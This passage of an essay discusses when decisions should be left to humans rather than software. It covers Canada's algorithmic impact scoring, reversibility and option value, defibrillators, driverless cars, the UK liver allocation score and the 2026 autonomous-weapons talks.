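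| IV | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A human makes the final decision | Two experts review it and the Treasury Board approves it |

The table follows the April 2023 text of the directive, which the government amended in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing among the main changes, but no change to the level at which a human must decide. The Government of Canada's 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, still required a human decision at Levels III and IV, and added that humans should review the software's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness.

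### How points become a level

Departments find out a system's level by filling in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the scoring.

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 of these and questions about the decision's impact for up to 52. The rest concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.
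2. It answers 41 questions about mitigation, such as whether it consulted anyone and keeps an audit trail. These are worth up to 77 points.
3. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, the department deducts 15% from its risk score.
4. It divides the result by 169. A score up to 25% means Level I, 26% to 50% Level II, 51% to 75% Level III and anything higher Level IV.

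The published bands leave a gap between 50% and 51%. If the tool rounds to the nearest whole percentage, a system with 85 points is in Level II and one with 86 is in Level III.

Suppose two agencies use the same software to decide disability claims and give the same answers to every question except what would happen if they did not deploy the system. The first says it could cope. The second says it could not deliver its service on time, an answer that added two points in an earlier version of the questionnaire. If the first agency scores 84 points, or 49.7%, its software may decide claims. The second then scores 86 points, or 50.9%, and an official must decide every claim.

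Claimants at both agencies have the same amount to lose. The extra points have a rationale, since an agency that depends on its software will find it harder to switch the software off when something goes wrong. But as a result, the agency that says it can't keep up by hand must now decide by hand.

A single mitigation point can also change a system's level. A system with 95 risk points and 61 mitigation points scores 56%, which puts it in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its risk score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and it drops to Level II. In one published assessment, a department earned a point for logging the occasions when staff overrode the software. Such a log may help staff catch errors, which is a fair reason to trust the software more, but it does not make the effects of a wrong decision easier to undo.

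### Recalculating unemployment benefits

That assessment, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, concerns unemployment insurance. When new information arrives about a past claim, the department has to recalculate the benefit. It handles about 300,000 of these tasks a year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained software to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that it could close the cases where it predicted no change and assign the others to officers.

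The system scored 30 points on an older version of the questionnaire, which put it in Level I. Eighteen of the points came from questions about data, such as whether the software used personal information and drew on several sources. Only seven came from questions about how severe, lasting and reversible its effects were. The department rated the effects reversible and brief because the software would shrink the backlog and let officers concentrate on critical tasks, but those benefits have no bearing on whether anyone can undo a mistake. It gave the same explanation for its ratings on rights and on equality and dignity.

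Elsewhere the department says the worst case is that the software classes a claim as unchanged when the claimant is due more money. The department also reports that the software identifies unchanged claims accurately 90% of the time. If that means one in ten closed claims should have changed, closing 100,000 claims would leave 10,000 errors, some of them underpayments.

An error is reversible in practice only if somebody who could reverse it finds out. Staff check a random sample of closed claims, and an officer will recalculate if a claimant asks, so an underpaid claimant can get the money. But the directive required no notice at Level I, and people who do not know that software closed their case have little reason to ask. The 2024 draft would have ended the exemption from notice.

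Other departments have published assessments of systems with more obviously serious effects. The Open Government Portal lists one for software that helps officials assess whether students qualify for a longer study permit, and another for a border agency programme that lets people report by smartphone and uses facial recognition.

### What counts as irreversible

Suppose an official, relying on such software, wrongly refuses to extend a student's permit. She goes home, and eight months later a court overturns the refusal. The government can issue the permit and refund her fees, but it can't give back the eight months. If the university has given her place to someone else, the government can only offer her money for the loss.

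It is more useful to judge a decision's reversibility by how much of the loss would remain after the best available remedy than to ask whether compensation counts as reversal. If it did, hardly any official decision would be irreversible, since courts award money even for a lost limb, and if it did not, almost every decision that matters would be irreversible, because nobody can give back lost time. An underpaid pensioner who receives the arrears with interest has lost very little. Someone whose house the authorities wrongly demolished can buy another, but cannot get back the one where their children grew up. Killing is irreversible on any version of the test, which is why reversibility is so important in arguments about weapons.

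On this test, irreversibility is a matter of degree, and the directive describes it that way, with effects that are "likely reversible" at one level and "difficult to reverse" at the next.

Refusals and delays can be irreversible too. A man who is refused a visa to visit his dying mother can apply again, but that won't help him if she has already died. He would also miss the visit if the answer came too late. So a rule that reserves irreversible decisions for humans can cause irreversible losses if humans are slower. If officials took nine months over disability claims that software could settle in a day, some claimants would die before getting a decision.

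A defender might reply that causing a loss is worse than failing to prevent one. That is a reasonable defence for a town that leaves an unauthorised house standing for another month while an official considers the case. It doesn't work for a benefit agency, because withholding money the agency owes someone is already a wrong. The agency could let software approve claims and send only the refusals to officials, as German authorities do in some fields, which would spare most qualified claimants the wait. But approvals can also be irreversible, as when an authority lets someone drain a marsh.

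A test based on irreversibility alone would reserve too many decisions for humans, because some permanent effects are minor. A council that fells a healthy tree leaves a permanent gap, but few people would want a law that kept software from choosing the tree. The test therefore also needs some measure of severity.

In the directive's descriptions, severity and permanence rise together, from slight and reversible effects at Level I to grave and permanent ones at Level IV. This leaves no obvious place for a night's wrongful detention, which is grave but brief, or for a permanent note on an immigrant's file that she once sent in a form late. The note's permanence hardly matters unless officials hold it against her at her next application, and in that case its effect is not slight.

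In mixed cases like these, the points determine the level. The department adds the points together, so answering that the effects are permanent raises the score by the same amount whether those effects are trivial or disastrous.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have analyzed how much permanence should count in a decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when people will know more later about what it is worth. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to companies that can't recover what they spend on a new plant. In both cases, acting now gives up the chance to choose differently after learning more, a loss that is easy to overlook.

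Imagine a town could gain €100,000 by demolishing an old warehouse and selling the land. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the building is historically important, in which case demolition would be a loss of €200,000. A survey will settle the question within a year.

- If the town demolishes now, it can expect 0.7 × €100,000 − 0.3 × €200,000 = €10,000.
- If it waits and demolishes only an unimportant building, it can expect 0.7 × €100,000 = €70,000, minus the cost of a year's delay.

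A simple comparison of gains and losses favours demolishing now over never demolishing, but waiting is better still if the delay costs less than €60,000. That is the value of keeping the option open, and equals the loss the town can expect to avoid by waiting (0.3 × €200,000).

Waiting for the survey is worth less when the choice is easier to undo or the possible loss is smaller. If the town could restore the warehouse perfectly for €5,000, waiting would save it only €1,500 on average. If demolishing an important building cost the town €200 instead of €200,000, waiting would save it €60 on average. This calculation treats small permanent effects better than the questionnaire does, because it multiplies the likelihood of a loss by its size.

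The calculation supports caution and gathering more information, regardless of who orders the survey or reads the result. Software that held the file until the survey arrived would gain the full €60,000.

This argument supports using a human decider only as a source of information. An official who visits the warehouse may notice a painted ceiling that nobody entered in the records, and she is worth sending if her visits prevent losses greater than they cost. The case for sending her would weaken if software became better at finding such buildings. An irreversible decision may also call for someone who can be held accountable for it, but that reason would apply even if no further information were expected.

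Option value is a more lasting reason to be careful about the delegation itself, and it applies even if every decision is minor. If a department hands its recalculations to software and lets its trained officers go, after some years nobody will know how to do the work by hand. Each recalculation may be easy to correct, but the move to software will be very hard to reverse. Canada's questionnaire touches on this, since departments must state whether a project will have major effects on the number or roles of staff. A department could keep the option of returning to human decisions by having officers decide some cases from start to finish, which would preserve their skills and provide a check on the software.

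One of the tool's instructions conflicts with the economists' reasoning. In the warehouse example, uncertainty about a permanent loss makes waiting worthwhile. But the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions but lenient for risk questions, so a department that does not know whether its software's effects are reversible scores them as if they were. Departments must repeat the assessment before the system goes into use, when they may know more.

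### What grading solves and what it leaves

Kolber would call Canada's four-level scale a smoother law than a single cut-off, because its duties increase at several points instead of all at once. The agency with 84 points must still tell the public that it uses the software and have an expert review it, so a misplaced cut-off harms its claimants less than it would under an all-or-nothing rule.

The requirement for a human decision still begins abruptly, between Levels II and III. A department could phase this in too by having officials decide a share of cases that grows with the score, perhaps one in ten at 40 points and half at 80. That would suit a scheme designed to catch errors, since officials would decide a larger share of the cases where errors do more damage. It would not satisfy Susienka, whose objection to handing over grave decisions does not depend on errors. On that view, a claimant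 whose case is decided by software gains nothing when an official decides someone else's.

Someone also has to choose the weights in a graded scale, and the choice has a large effect. A system that scored the maximum on every impact question and nothing elsewhere would have 52 points, or 31%, which is Level II. Software could then take decisions with the gravest and most permanent effects that the questionnaire can record. No real system would score nothing elsewhere, because decisions about people nearly always use personal data. But the unemployment insurance software scored only 21 points outside the impact questions, so the maximum for impact would bring it to 73, which is 43% on the current scale and still Level II. The comparison is rough because that assessment used the older version.

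This is hard to reconcile with the directive's descriptions, which define the levels by their effects on people. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* also distinguished the levels by reversibility and duration. The current edition lists those two factors alongside the system's operating context and the risks in its data.

The questionnaire is right to ask about data, because software that relies on poor or scattered records makes more mistakes. It therefore measures both how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be. But it adds the two together, so a system with messy data and harmless effects can score higher than one with good data that ends people's pensions. Its designers could avoid this by setting a minimum level for any system whose effects are both grave and hard to reverse, whatever its total score.

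### Challenging a published score

Defenders of the scale can accept that its weights and cut-offs are choices but argue that anyone can inspect them. The Government of Canada's *aia eia js*, a public copy of the tool's code, lists each answer's weight next to it. Anyone who thinks that data count for too much can say by how many points. The government must review the directive every two years and has amended it three times since 2019. For the third review, it consulted more than 30 groups, including universities, unions and civil society organisations.

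Critics can also question particular answers. Anyone can read the unemployment insurance assessment and see that the department commented on backlogs where it should have explained why errors are reversible. An official who privately judges that a decision isn't serious enough to need her attention leaves no such record to dispute. Under a draft of the Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist*, expert reviewers also consider whether mistakes in the answers suggest a different impact level.

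The checks are weakest where a department has scored itself too low. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that the process relies on self-assessment, and the people who fill in the form often want the system to go ahead. Expert review begins only at Level II, so a department that underrates its software's effects and places it at Level I also avoids the reviewers who might have noticed the mistake. The Treasury Board Secretariat could close much of this gap by sending a random sample of Level I assessments to experts.

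However, correcting a single answer may not change who decides. If reviewers had persuaded the department that an unnoticed underpayment is irreversible, the software's score would have risen by a few points and remained far below Level III. Critics who want an official to decide those claims would have to argue for a different weighting. They can use the published figures to make that argument, but a new weighting would come too late for claimants whose cases the software has already closed.

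## Defibrillators, driverless cars and donor organs

On a scale like Canada's, a decision that could end someone's life would score near the top. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation singles out life and death decisions with a rule that people should not ordinarily cede them to AI systems, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary.

This criterion is less sharp than it looks. Death has no degrees, unlike significance or reversibility, but most decisions only change the probability of a death. A town that raises a speed limit and a doctor who switches a patient to another blood pressure tablet both slightly change somebody's chance of dying. If such decisions count, the criterion reserves all of driving and most of medicine for humans. Its defenders will want to limit it to decisions on which somebody's survival directly depends, but machines already take several of those.

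### Implanted defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator is a device that surgeons usually place under the skin near the collarbone, with a wire running into the heart. It treats dangerous rhythms in the heart's lower chambers in roughly four steps.

1. The wire picks up the electrical signal of each heartbeat, and the device measures the time between beats.
2. If enough beats come faster than a programmed rate, often around 200 a minute, the device classes the rhythm as possibly dangerous.
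3. Many devices then check whether the fast rhythm started in the upper chambers, where it is usually less dangerous.
4. If the rhythm still counts as dangerous, the device may first send a burst of small pulses to interrupt it. If that fails, or the rhythm is very fast, it charges up and delivers a shock.

Nobody approves the shock. The patient may already be unconscious, and the chance of survival falls with every minute of delay.

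The MADIT-II trial tested implanted defibrillators in people whose hearts had been weakened by a heart attack. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of patients with an implant died, compared with 19.8% of those without one, so the implants prevented about one death for every 18 people who had them. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* reports that 13% of the trial's implant patients received an inappropriate shock within two years, or roughly two people for each death prevented.

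Implanted defibrillators misfire for several reasons, according to *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)*. A harmless rhythm from the heart's upper chambers can drive the lower ones fast enough to look dangerous. The device can also count the signal of the heart muscle resetting itself as an extra beat, or pick up noise from a damaged wire.

Estimates of how often inappropriate shocks happen vary with the device, its settings and the patients. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* cites a study of newer detection software in which the rate was 1.9% a year. *Modern subcutaneous implantable defibrillator therapy in patients with cardiomyopathies and channelopathies* describes a registry of people with devices under the skin and no wire inside the heart, 3.5% of whom had an inappropriate shock in the first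 year. The PRAETORIAN trial found a first-year rate of about 10% for both types of device.

An inappropriate shock is painful and often frightening, and older studies linked it to a 1.5- to 2-fold increase in mortality. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* describes a later analysis of five trials in which only a first appropriate shock was associated with a higher risk of death. One explanation is that people who need shocks have sicker hearts.

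Doctors can program a defibrillator to wait longer or to react only to faster rhythms. This spares patients some needless shocks but may delay one they need. Whoever chooses the settings decides how many needless shocks are worth accepting to avoid missing a dangerous rhythm. That person makes the value judgement before the emergency, and the device applies it. Researchers also classify a shock as appropriate partly by whether the rhythm met the programmed criteria. Hardly anyone would want the device to wait for a cardiologist's approval, because people would die while it waited.

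### Emergency braking and driverless cars

Automatic emergency braking uses radar or cameras to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. If the gap is 20 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, a collision is two seconds away. The car warns the driver and brakes if the driver does too little. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, estimates that this prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one in front. Those are about a quarter of all crashes, so the technology would prevent about one crash in eight. It can also brake for an obstacle that isn't there, which endangers the people behind. The EU restricts automated loan refusals but has required emergency braking in all new cars since July 2024.

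A driverless car takes over the whole task of driving. It tracks nearby road users with its sensors, predicts where they will go and chooses its own speed and path. A Waymo car can request information from a remote worker to help it interpret an unusual situation, but it brakes and swerves without human approval.

Researchers now have the crash data that Moor lacked when he argued that passengers might have to lose their override. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed 2025 study of about 56 million miles driven by Waymo's cars found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers. The most independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. Its researchers removed duplicates and trivial scrapes from the crash reports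 and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

The advantage varied by city. Waymo's rate for police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. The Institute could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish their mileage, so the result is weak evidence about driverless cars in general.

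Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and report 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. That is about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The company counts crashes whoever was at fault and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. The comparison has three limits:

- It covers surface streets only, in cities with little snow.
- The human benchmark includes people who were drunk or texting, so the figures do not show that the software beats a careful, sober driver.
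- Waymo has not driven far enough to compare deaths on their own. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles yields too few to compare.

Deaths matter most for the life and death criterion, but the evidence on them is still indirect. The serious-injury figures make it likely that driverless cars also kill fewer people. If so, a rule that kept humans at the wheel would lead to more deaths, though a cautious regulator could reasonably wait for data on driving on motorways and in snow.

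### Germany's rules for unavoidable accidents

In 2016, the German transport minister appointed a commission that included philosophers, lawyers, engineers and consumer advocates, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The commission's report (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017) did not object to machines controlling cars in life-threatening situations. It held that introducing such systems could be an ethical duty if they reduced harm, and one of its 20 rules requires a car to reach a safe condition in an emergency without human help.

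The commission was stricter about accidents in which harm is unavoidable:

- Cars must put human life first and accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people.
- They must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset one victim against another, although programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.
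- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't.

The commission's rule on "genuine dilemmatic decisions", such as choosing between one human life and another, comes closest to reserving decisions for humans. The commission held that nobody can program such decisions so that they are ethically unquestionable, and that software must not replace the judgement of a responsible driver. In its example, a driver on a hillside road comes upon children playing and can either drive over the cliff or risk killing them. If the car decides, a programmer has determined in advance whether the driver should die. The programmer may have chosen correctly, but the driver no longer makes the choice.

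The reasoning is partly legal. In German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable, because a court can consider afterwards what the driver faced. The commission thought such retrospective judgements could not easily become general rules. One reason is that a programmer who writes the rule in advance is under no pressure that could excuse it.

Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* includes an interview with commission member Christoph Lütge about the rules, under the heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". But a driverless taxi has no driver to decide instead. Programming a car always to brake in its lane also determines who gets hit, even if nobody wrote a rule about whom to save. In practice, the commission's rule limits the grounds on which a programmer may decide,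 but does not put a human in charge at the moment of the crash.

The commission tried to reconcile this with programming that reduces the number of victims. It noted that programmers write the software before anyone knows who will be injured. If the software lowers the risk to every road user equally, it was also in the interest of the people it later harms, much as compulsory vaccination is in everyone's interest although it injures a few. The commission would not conclude from this that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It also could not agree on what should happen when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how to save as many as possible. Transplant services face a similar question whenever a liver becomes available.

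### Livers and the Transplant Benefit Score

More people need donor livers than can get them, so giving a liver to one patient may mean that another dies waiting. The decision is high-stakes and irreversible, and *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* points out that it involves competing values such as urgency, utility and justice. It therefore meets most of the proposed criteria for decisions reserved for humans.

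Three simple rules can each choose a different patient. Suppose doctors expect the following survival for three patients who could use the same liver.

| Patient | Without a transplant | With this liver | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 months | 30 months | 27 months |
| Ben | 12 months | 48 months | 36 months |
| Carol | 36 months | 58 months | 22 months |

A rule based on urgency gives the liver to Ana, who will die soonest without it. A rule based on utility gives it to Carol, who will live longest with it. A rule based on benefit gives it to Ben, who gains the most.

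Since March 2018, the UK has allocated livers from deceased donors by how much each patient is expected to benefit. Before that, the national service offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need, according to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues. Under the new scheme, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable patient from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. The score is the number of extra days the patient is expected to live over five years if given that liver. The software then offers the liver to a named patient.

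The evidence for choosing benefit came partly from simulations. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that a benefit rule reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced more life-years than rules based on need or utility. The life-years result was predictable, because the benefit rule ranks patients by life-years gained. *Benefit in liver transplantation* reports that after Germany began ranking patients by urgency in 2006, the average urgency score at which a patient received a liver rose from 25 to 34, and survival after transplants fell. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* notes that specialists still disagree about whether benefit should count at all.

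People remain involved in allocating livers in the UK. The policy comes from NHS Blood and Transplant's Liver Advisory Group, and a clinical governance body reviews it every year. British Liver Trust's *New system for allocating livers for transplant is now live* explains that "super urgent" patients, who will not survive long without a liver, always come first. Doctors can decline a liver on a patient's behalf, and the scheme offered one patient 34 livers. But doctors have no offer to consider for a patient who never reaches the top of the ranking.

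Patients with "variant syndromes" need a transplant but are at less risk of dying soon. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the scheme also randomly assigns about 10% of the livers that reach its routine stage to this group, and here too no human picks the recipient.

### Patients the score disadvantaged

The scheme counts only the first five years (1,826 days) after a transplant, so a patient who will probably live another 40 years gets no credit for the rest. Researchers who modelled the scheme found that it typically predicted 263 days of survival without a transplant for older patients and 1,599 days with one. For younger patients it predicted 861 and 1,573 days, so their gain was only about half as large. They also found that some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer while their disease was still too mild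 to qualify for a transplant, whereas many younger patients had to become severely ill first.

AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* describes how a patient named Meredith discovered the pattern using an app for exploring the score. It also quotes a Birmingham liver specialist who told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough, however ill. The modelling suggests that this was an exaggeration for at least some younger patients, but it confirms that the score is biased against them as a group.

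Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) argued in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that implausible results showed the need for transparency. People with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people's thirties, report unusually long waits. The patient group PSC Support, in *NLOS*, attributes these waits partly to the weighting of age and partly to a score that ignores patients' quality of life while they wait.

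The service has changed the score, though slowly. It recalculated the statistical estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient after its monitoring committee discussed it. In 2025 it carried out a full review, for which the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients' views. The draft recommended that a new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable, should include quality of life in measuring need, and should let patients appeal. PSC Support complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. At the end of 2025, the service's medical director announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025) that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 critique, and Lisa Mumford would lead the next phase.

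The results so far do not settle whether these faults mean doctors should allocate livers instead. In the years before the scheme, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, and the pandemic disrupted part of that period.

Doctors still have more discretion over livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which the scheme leaves to the transplant centres. PSC Support calls this arrangement a lifeline because it lets doctors help patients whom the score disadvantages, and wants to keep it until a new scheme has proved fair. This is good evidence that individual judgement can correct a flawed formula. But, as with Canada's published scores, a flaw in the formula is easier to find than the same flaw spread across the separate decisions of seven centres.

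### Four ways to tell the cases apart

A defender of the criterion can accept all these machines and argue that they differ from the decisions UNESCO had in mind. The table shows where each of the four usual distinctions applies.

| Distinction | Defibrillator | Emergency braking | Driverless car | Liver score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine saves and does not kill | Yes | Almost always | Not always | Yes, but it leaves others waiting |
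| The person at risk consented | Yes | Not people in other cars | Passengers, but not pedestrians | To joining the list, hardly to the formula |
| A human has no time to decide | Yes | Yes | Only in emergencies | No |
| Humans set the rule in advance | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The distinction between saving and killing explains the defibrillator best. It also covers the liver score if leaving someone without a scarce organ differs morally from killing them, as most people believe. It does not explain driverless cars. Even if they halve road deaths, some of the people they hit would have been safe with a human driver, and their families will not accept that the car merely failed to save them. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving compared such deaths to those caused by a faulty airbag, which remain wrongs even if the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution and so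 may not be liable.

The same distinction would also permit too much. Software that decided when to withdraw intensive care would only be letting patients die, and many people who accept defibrillators would want a doctor and the family to make that decision. If the criterion covers only killing, machines may take such decisions unless there is another reason to reserve them for humans.

Consent fully explains why a defibrillator may decide to shock a patient, who agrees to the implant and can ask a doctor to switch off its shocks. Passengers consent to ride in a driverless taxi, but the pedestrians it passes do not, which may be why the commission forbade sacrificing people who take no part in creating the risk. Liver patients agree to join the waiting list, but they have no other list to choose, like the borrower with only one lender left. Consent is a strong reason to let a machine decide,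 but a lack of consent is a poor reason to forbid it. Cars may brake automatically in an emergency, for example, without the consent of the drivers ahead of them.

The strongest reason for automating shocks and emergency braking is that a human can't approve them in time, so requiring approval would in practice forbid them. For cars, this reason applies to the last second before a crash but not to the choice of an ordinary speed. Having someone supervise the software may not solve the problem, because IIHS warns that supervising partial automation is monotonous and drivers' attention fades. The commission also opposed sudden handovers, which would make a human responsible without giving them time to act.

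Doctors do have time to choose who receives a donor liver, which stays usable for hours. They used to make that choice themselves, and did so again for any clinically urgent patient between March and July 2020, when the pandemic interrupted named offers. Only consistency or better results can therefore justify the formula. A shortage of time can also result from design, as when a hospital cuts its staff until nobody can review the software's decisions. A shortage of time therefore excuses a machine's decision only if people had good grounds for building a system that works at that speed.

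The last distinction, that humans set the rule in advance, covers every case to some extent. Cardiologists choose the defibrillator's settings and a committee writes the policy for livers. The driverless car fits less well because it learns much of its behaviour from data. But there are people behind every automated decision, as Greene and Huq both observed, and even a landmine follows a rule that somebody chose beforehand. If a rule set in advance is enough, the criterion reserves no decisions for humans.

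The commission's argument about vaccination suggests a stricter version. People may fix a life-and-death rule in advance if nobody can yet tell whom it will harm and if it lowers everyone's risk equally. A defibrillator's settings roughly meet this test, because they protect the same patient they may harm. Driverless cars may come close. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 82% fewer that injure motorcyclists, so both groups benefit, though not equally.

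The liver score fails the test, because a 30-year-old with PSC can tell before any donor dies that the formula will rank her low. The commission's ban on distinguishing people by age or physical constitution would also rule out the score, which is calculated from such facts. But age can be evidence of how long a transplant patient will survive, whereas using it in a crash would mean deciding whose life is worth more. The five-year limit weakens this defence of the score, because it ignores most of the years a young patient stands to gain.

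No rule for allocating scarce livers could lower everyone's risk equally, because any rule puts somebody last. A rule can be justified if people chose it openly, considered those it disadvantages and can change it. Patient groups have mostly asked for this kind of control. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) calls for independent experts to review the calculation and for the service to publish it in a form patients can understand. PSC Support also wants patients to be able to see their scores and appeal. None of this requires a human to choose who receives each liver, although an appeal requires a human to reconsider particular cases.

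### A narrower criterion

As worded, the life and death criterion covers too much. Barring machines from deciding when to defibrillate or brake in an emergency would kill people and protect nobody. UNESCO's phrase "as a rule" allows exceptions but gives no way to identify them. Choosing them depends on some other feature, such as whether the patient agreed or whether a human had time to decide, and that feature then determines where the line falls.

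A defender could instead reserve for humans only the decision to deliberately kill a particular person. This version permits all four machines, since none of them selects someone in order to kill them, and it matches the strong intuition that a weapon differs from a pacemaker. But death alone cannot justify this rule, because people die in the permitted cases too. The defender might appeal to the risk of error, but that reason weakens as machines improve. The defender might also argue that somebody must be answerable for a killing, or that having a machine select a person to die fails to respect that person. Both arguments apply beyond killing, since someone sentenced by software to 20 years in prison could make the same complaints.

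## Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

A rule that reserves only deliberate killing for humans would matter most in war. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Whoever sets it up gives it a target profile, such as the heat of a tank's engine or the signal of a military radar, and it attacks whatever matches. The Turkish news outlet Anews points out that the user may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when or where.

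Under this definition, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it does. A drone that flies itself but leaves the firing to a pilot is not autonomous, while a weapon with no AI may be.

### Mines and missile defences

By this definition, armies have used autonomous weapons for well over a century. A landmine's target profile is a certain weight on a pressure plate, and nobody approves the explosion. An anti-personnel mine goes off under a child as readily as under a soldier, which is a large part of why most states have joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty banning such mines.

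Automatic missile defences also fit the definition. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has put on its ships since 1980, can detect an incoming missile, calculate whether it threatens the ship and open fire. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, so a captain who insisted on approving each burst could lose the ship. As with defibrillators, there is little time to decide, and the target is usually unmanned.

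The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons uses almost the same definition, but it leaves out mines and exempts many supervised defences of ships and bases from its senior review. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups also distinguish among autonomous weapons, asking states to prohibit some and regulate the others. The dispute is therefore mostly about where to draw a line among weapons that all act without approval.

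### Where the talks stand

Governments discuss that line under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In September 2026 they agreed on a text from the treaty's expert group, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. The text sets out elements of a possible instrument but leaves open whether that instrument would be binding.

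In October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The International Committee of the Red Cross described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, in a statement reported by Anews. Support was already this broad in 2024, when the full Assembly adopted a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against, according to UN records. The vote on the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) was 164 to 6.

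The convention's review conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that participants settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* shows that the group's previous mandate also left the instrument's nature open, so the change is modest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

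According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, around 100 states in Geneva supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The number of supporters was far lower than the 163 in New York. Some states that vote in the General Assembly do not belong to the convention, and a government can call for an instrument without wanting a treaty.

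Russia voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023, after its delegate told the committee that it also opposed several individual paragraphs, according to the United Nations record. But in October 2025 its delegate declared Russia's commitment to the convention and welcomed the expert group's work, according to a United Nations transcript. These positions are consistent for a government that prefers a forum where nobody can outvote it. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, citing the *Guardian*, reports that diplomats accused the Russian delegation of deliberately dragging out the Geneva talks. They said the American delegation sought a consensus statement, though it too refused a binding treaty. Britain, France, Germany and Japan also preferred a non-binding agreement.

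Some of these delegates argue that existing law is enough. International humanitarian law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. If an army can't use a weapon in line with those duties, using it is already illegal. This is a reasonable argument against a new rule that only repeats the duties, but a weaker one against a rule that forbids machines from targeting people, because current law has no general ban of that kind.

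### What the ICRC would ban

In October 2023, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, declared that humans must keep control of life-and-death decisions. Taken literally, that principle is too broad, as UNESCO's phrase is. The ICRC's actual proposal is much narrower. In *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024), it asks states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or "designed or used to apply force against persons", and to restrict the rest.

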